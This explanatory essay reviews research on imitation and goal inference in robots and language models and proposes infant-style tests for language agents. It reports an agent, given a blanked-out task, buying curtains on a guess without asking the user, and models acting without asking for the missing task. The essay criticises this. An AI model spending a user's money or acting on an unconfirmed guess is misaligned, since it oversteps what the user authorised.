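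In a separate demonstration, a robot in a real kitchen used a goal inferred from one of these videos. The person in the video had moved a sugar box, but the robot did not move the one in its kitchen because that box was not in the way.

The program would also leave out a tap on a lid, because its goals describe only where objects are and whether food is cooked, and a tap changes neither. It would do this without judging the tap useless, and it cannot represent the possibility that the cook taps because that is how her family does it. Huang and colleagues also assume that the demonstrator is trying to make her goal clear, so a cook who pushes the box further than necessary because she is in a hurry could mislead the program.

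### Explanations written as programs

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes a system that can propose a much wider range of goals. It first reconstructs the objects in a demonstration. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then writes possible explanations as short Python programs. Each program takes a scene and returns goals, their order and any constraints, such as putting the utensils in a pot upright and in order of size.

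A planner then works out how a person with those aims might have acted in the demonstrated scene. The system scores each program by how sensible it makes the demonstration look, and the model uses the scores to propose better programs. After several rounds, the robot runs the best program in a new scene and plans its own movements.

The scoring uses the same kind of choice rule as the lamp calculation, but applies it twice: once to the demonstrator's strategy, which was probably a good one, and once to the movements used to carry it out, which were probably fairly efficient. A strategy scores better if many low-effort movements can achieve it than if it depends on one lucky movement. A detour suggests an intermediate goal only if a more direct route would otherwise have been better, which is close to the reasoning attributed to infants who see that the demonstrator's hands are free.

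The score also favours explanations that narrow down what the demonstrator might have done. Suppose only one in 50 low-effort ways to put a mug on a coaster would keep it upright throughout. If the demonstrator keeps it upright, the evidence for an "upright" requirement grows by a factor of 50. If half of the low-effort ways would keep it upright, the factor is only two.

This is sensible if the mug is full, but it could also turn a personal habit into a requirement. A habit with exceptions causes the opposite problem, because the system gives a program no credit if any demonstration violates its requirements. A rule that the man always taps before opening a jar would fail on the tenth jar, when he doesn't tap, unless some feature of that jar let the program account for the exception.

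Zandonati and colleagues first tested the system on 35 tasks in a simple two-dimensional world, such as moving the largest triangle to one corner and the rest to another. On the 25 tasks that mainly involved space and order, it behaved correctly in new scenes 30 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 59 per cent after three. A vision-language model that revised its own programs without the planner's scores was correct 19 and 22 per cent of the time. On the other ten tasks, which added conditions and counting, the full system was correct only 24 per cent of the time after three demonstrations.

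They then tested the system on four long tidying and sorting tasks with a real robot arm. It found the intended program for three of the four, whether it had seen one demonstration or three. Its planned behaviour was right in 42 per cent of new scenes after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Removing the planner's scores reduced the three-demonstration figure to 10 per cent. These figures describe plans tested in reconstructed scenes, and the real arm sometimes missed or dropped objects. Four tasks are too few to give a precise success rate, but the large drop suggests that the system's performance depends heavily on checking whether an explanation makes the behaviour sensible.

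The planner can only pick up, move and place objects, so this system would also need more actions before it could learn to tap a lid. Like most inverse reinforcement learning, it does not account for a demonstrator who is mistaken about what a step does.

### When the robot has different objects

A machine that understands the purpose of a demonstration should be able to achieve the same result when the original means is missing. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Imitator Game* by showing robots a video of a person doing a task and then changing the scene. They use research on infants and overimitation, including the lamp experiment, to name kinds of imitation, but do not claim that the robots reason as children do.

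The benchmark has four levels of difference between the person's scene and the robot's. The table illustrates each level with making tea and gives success rates on real robots. These rates are for five tasks outside the original training set, after the models had received ten robot demonstrations of each task. The average covers four models, of which XSkill did best overall. XSkill learns from video to match human movements with robot skills.

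| What changes | Example | Average success | XSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing important | The same tea bag in the same place | 42% | 53% |
| Layout | The tea bag is somewhere else | 42% | 57% |
| Appearance or shape | Loose tea replaces the tea bag | 39% | 56% |
| Kind of object | Matcha powder, which has to be mixed in | 29% | 29% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is using a different kind of object for the same purpose. But most of the drop in success at the last level comes from XSkill. The other three models average 33 per cent at the third level and 29 per cent at the fourth, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their success rates were already lower than XSkill's, so they also had less room to fall.

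The fall also doesn't show that the robots got the purpose wrong. One of the four models, π0.5, takes language instead of video, so it received a detailed caption that stated the intent, but its success still fell from 37 to 28 per cent. A robot that has been told somebody wants a hot drink can still fail because it can't work out how to mix the powder.

Without any robot demonstrations of the new tasks, the best model in simulation succeeded 13 per cent of the time. Human judges rated 29 per cent of XSkill's attempts on real robots successful. Current robots therefore mostly lack the ability that the benchmark measures. The benchmark doesn't test how robots choose which steps to copy, because Zhou and colleagues did not add useless steps or vary whether the demonstrator had been free to act differently. A robot that copied a useless step would still count as successful if it completed the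 task.

### Language models that continue the pattern

Language models can now do more than imitate. The model in Zandonati and colleagues' system, for example, writes new programs to explain demonstrations nobody has described to it. The 2023 claim by Alison Gopnik's group that language models imitate and do not innovate is no longer a good general description. But a model that can produce something new may still copy indiscriminately when it has a pattern to follow.

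Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, studied language models acting in a simulated household, science laboratory and online shop. The researchers stopped recorded tasks partway through and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The models could still see the earlier actions and the options for the next one, and the prompt allowed them to ask the user a question. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, acted without asking for the task in 81 per cent of its responses in the household, 37 per cent in the laboratory and 95 per cent in the shop.

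It usually acted when the next step was obvious from the earlier ones. In household situations of this kind, such as when it had carried an object to a closed safe, it acted in 99.7 per cent of responses, compared with 28.9 per cent when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, was on a page selling curtains where the previous action had selected grey. It noted that the goal was missing, reasoned that there was no point in clicking grey unless the user wanted grey, and bought the curtains. This crude form of inverse planning had some basis, since the recorded choice came from a run in which the task was known. But the model should have asked the user before spending their money on a guess.

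To study copying, Liu and colleagues also trained seven models on recorded demonstrations of tasks, then tested them with a changed goal that made the recorded next action wrong. In most settings, the models repeated the recorded action more often as training went on. One model correctly restated its task as putting two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the original recording.

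Liu and colleagues suggest an explanation that resembles causal confusion. A model can predict the next recorded action by checking what the user wants or by continuing a familiar sequence. Both methods work on the recordings, so training does little to favor the first.

They tried to correct this by penalizing the model when changing the task affected its predictions less than it had before training. For one small model, average success on unfamiliar kinds of tasks rose from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent. The replacement task had to be similar to the original, and random replacements gave results close to those of ordinary training. Similarly, comparing two demonstrations helps a child most when they differ only in the step she is unsure about.

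### Copying quirks along with rules

Wynn and colleagues' experiment, in which language models copied a group's quirks, more closely resembles the puzzle-box experiments. A small model joined two others in discussing difficult multiple-choice questions. The established pair followed an arbitrary rule, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or ending every message with the invented word "klomble", and nobody told the newcomer what the rule was. If the newcomer broke it, the pair replied only "No response", so the newcomer could not benefit from their reasoning.

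A newcomer that could only look back at earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when the researchers used a much stronger model. They therefore added a second model to study the group's messages and edit the newcomer's replies. This helped considerably, though success depended on the rule. On average, replies followed rules requiring a small insertion 61 per cent of the time, but rules requiring an exact count only 17 per cent of the time.

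The researchers then gave individual members of the group habits that nobody enforced. The editing models that followed the real rule best tended to copy these habits the most. In one case, the group required only a lightning bolt, but the model's description also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every message. In another case, the group required a star, but the model's description included only "velmish".

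A newcomer may copy everything even if it understands rules, though. If it includes both the lightning bolt and the star, it gets its answer but can't tell which symbol mattered. Like a child who copies a whole routine to be safe, it has little reason to experiment if the extra symbol does no harm.

One of the editing methods also gave the model a direct reason to copy the habits, because its prompt included an instruction to make the message consistent with the communication patterns in the group's conversations, and the habits were among those patterns. Two other methods put more weight on when the group refused to answer, and Wynn and colleagues found some evidence that this reduced unnecessary copying.

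To give copying a downside, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the group members long-winded habits, such as starting with a Shakespearean sonnet. A selective learner should have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule, but with the strongest editing model, both correct answers and rule-following fell by more than half. By contrast, children in the experiment by Keupp and colleagues copied a useless step less when it destroyed something valuable.

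Wynn and colleagues take the fall as evidence that the models kept copying despite the extra work. That is likely, but a sonnet is much more noticeable than an emoji as well as more work to write, so the experiment changed both factors at once. The editing models were also fairly small, and stronger ones may be more selective.

### Giving a language model the child's test

Wynn and colleagues varied which behaviour the group enforced, but not whether a demonstrator had an easier way to act. A test modelled on the lamp experiment could vary this too. A language model could read a log in which another agent turns a report into a web page using a slow converter called "brindle", when a quick export command would do the same job. The export command would be locked for that agent in half of the logs and available in the rest.

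The model would then get a new report and access to both tools. If it makes the inference attributed to the infants, it should use brindle more often when the other agent chose not to use the quick command than when that command was locked. If it only continues the pattern in the log, it should use brindle equally often in both cases. The model should first see that its own export command works, since it may otherwise infer that the lock applies to everyone and avoid the command. The logs without the lock message should contain an equally prominent message about something irrelevant, such as a broken printer, in case any warning distracts the model from the choice of tool.

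A second experiment could be modeled on the puzzle boxes. The other agent renames the report, immediately changes the name back and exports it. According to the log, the file has not changed. An experimenter could ask the model either to make a web page from the report or to "tove" it, an invented verb for the whole routine. In separate runs, she could ask the model whether the page would come out correctly without the renaming. If the model predicts that it would but still renames the file, a misunderstanding of the mechanism is probably not why it copies that step.

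If the model renames the file mainly when asked to "tove" the report, it may be treating the renaming as part of the named activity. The experimenter could then have the model review the work of an agent that skipped the renaming, just as children watched a puppet take the shortcut. She could also make the renaming break a colleague's links, to see whether the model drops the step when the step does harm.

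The experimenter would need many different tasks and several models. Running each version thousands of times would be easy, but repeated runs of one model on one task are more like testing the same infant again than testing a larger group. The tasks should also avoid blankets, lamps and puzzle boxes, because a model's training data may include descriptions of those experiments and what the children did.
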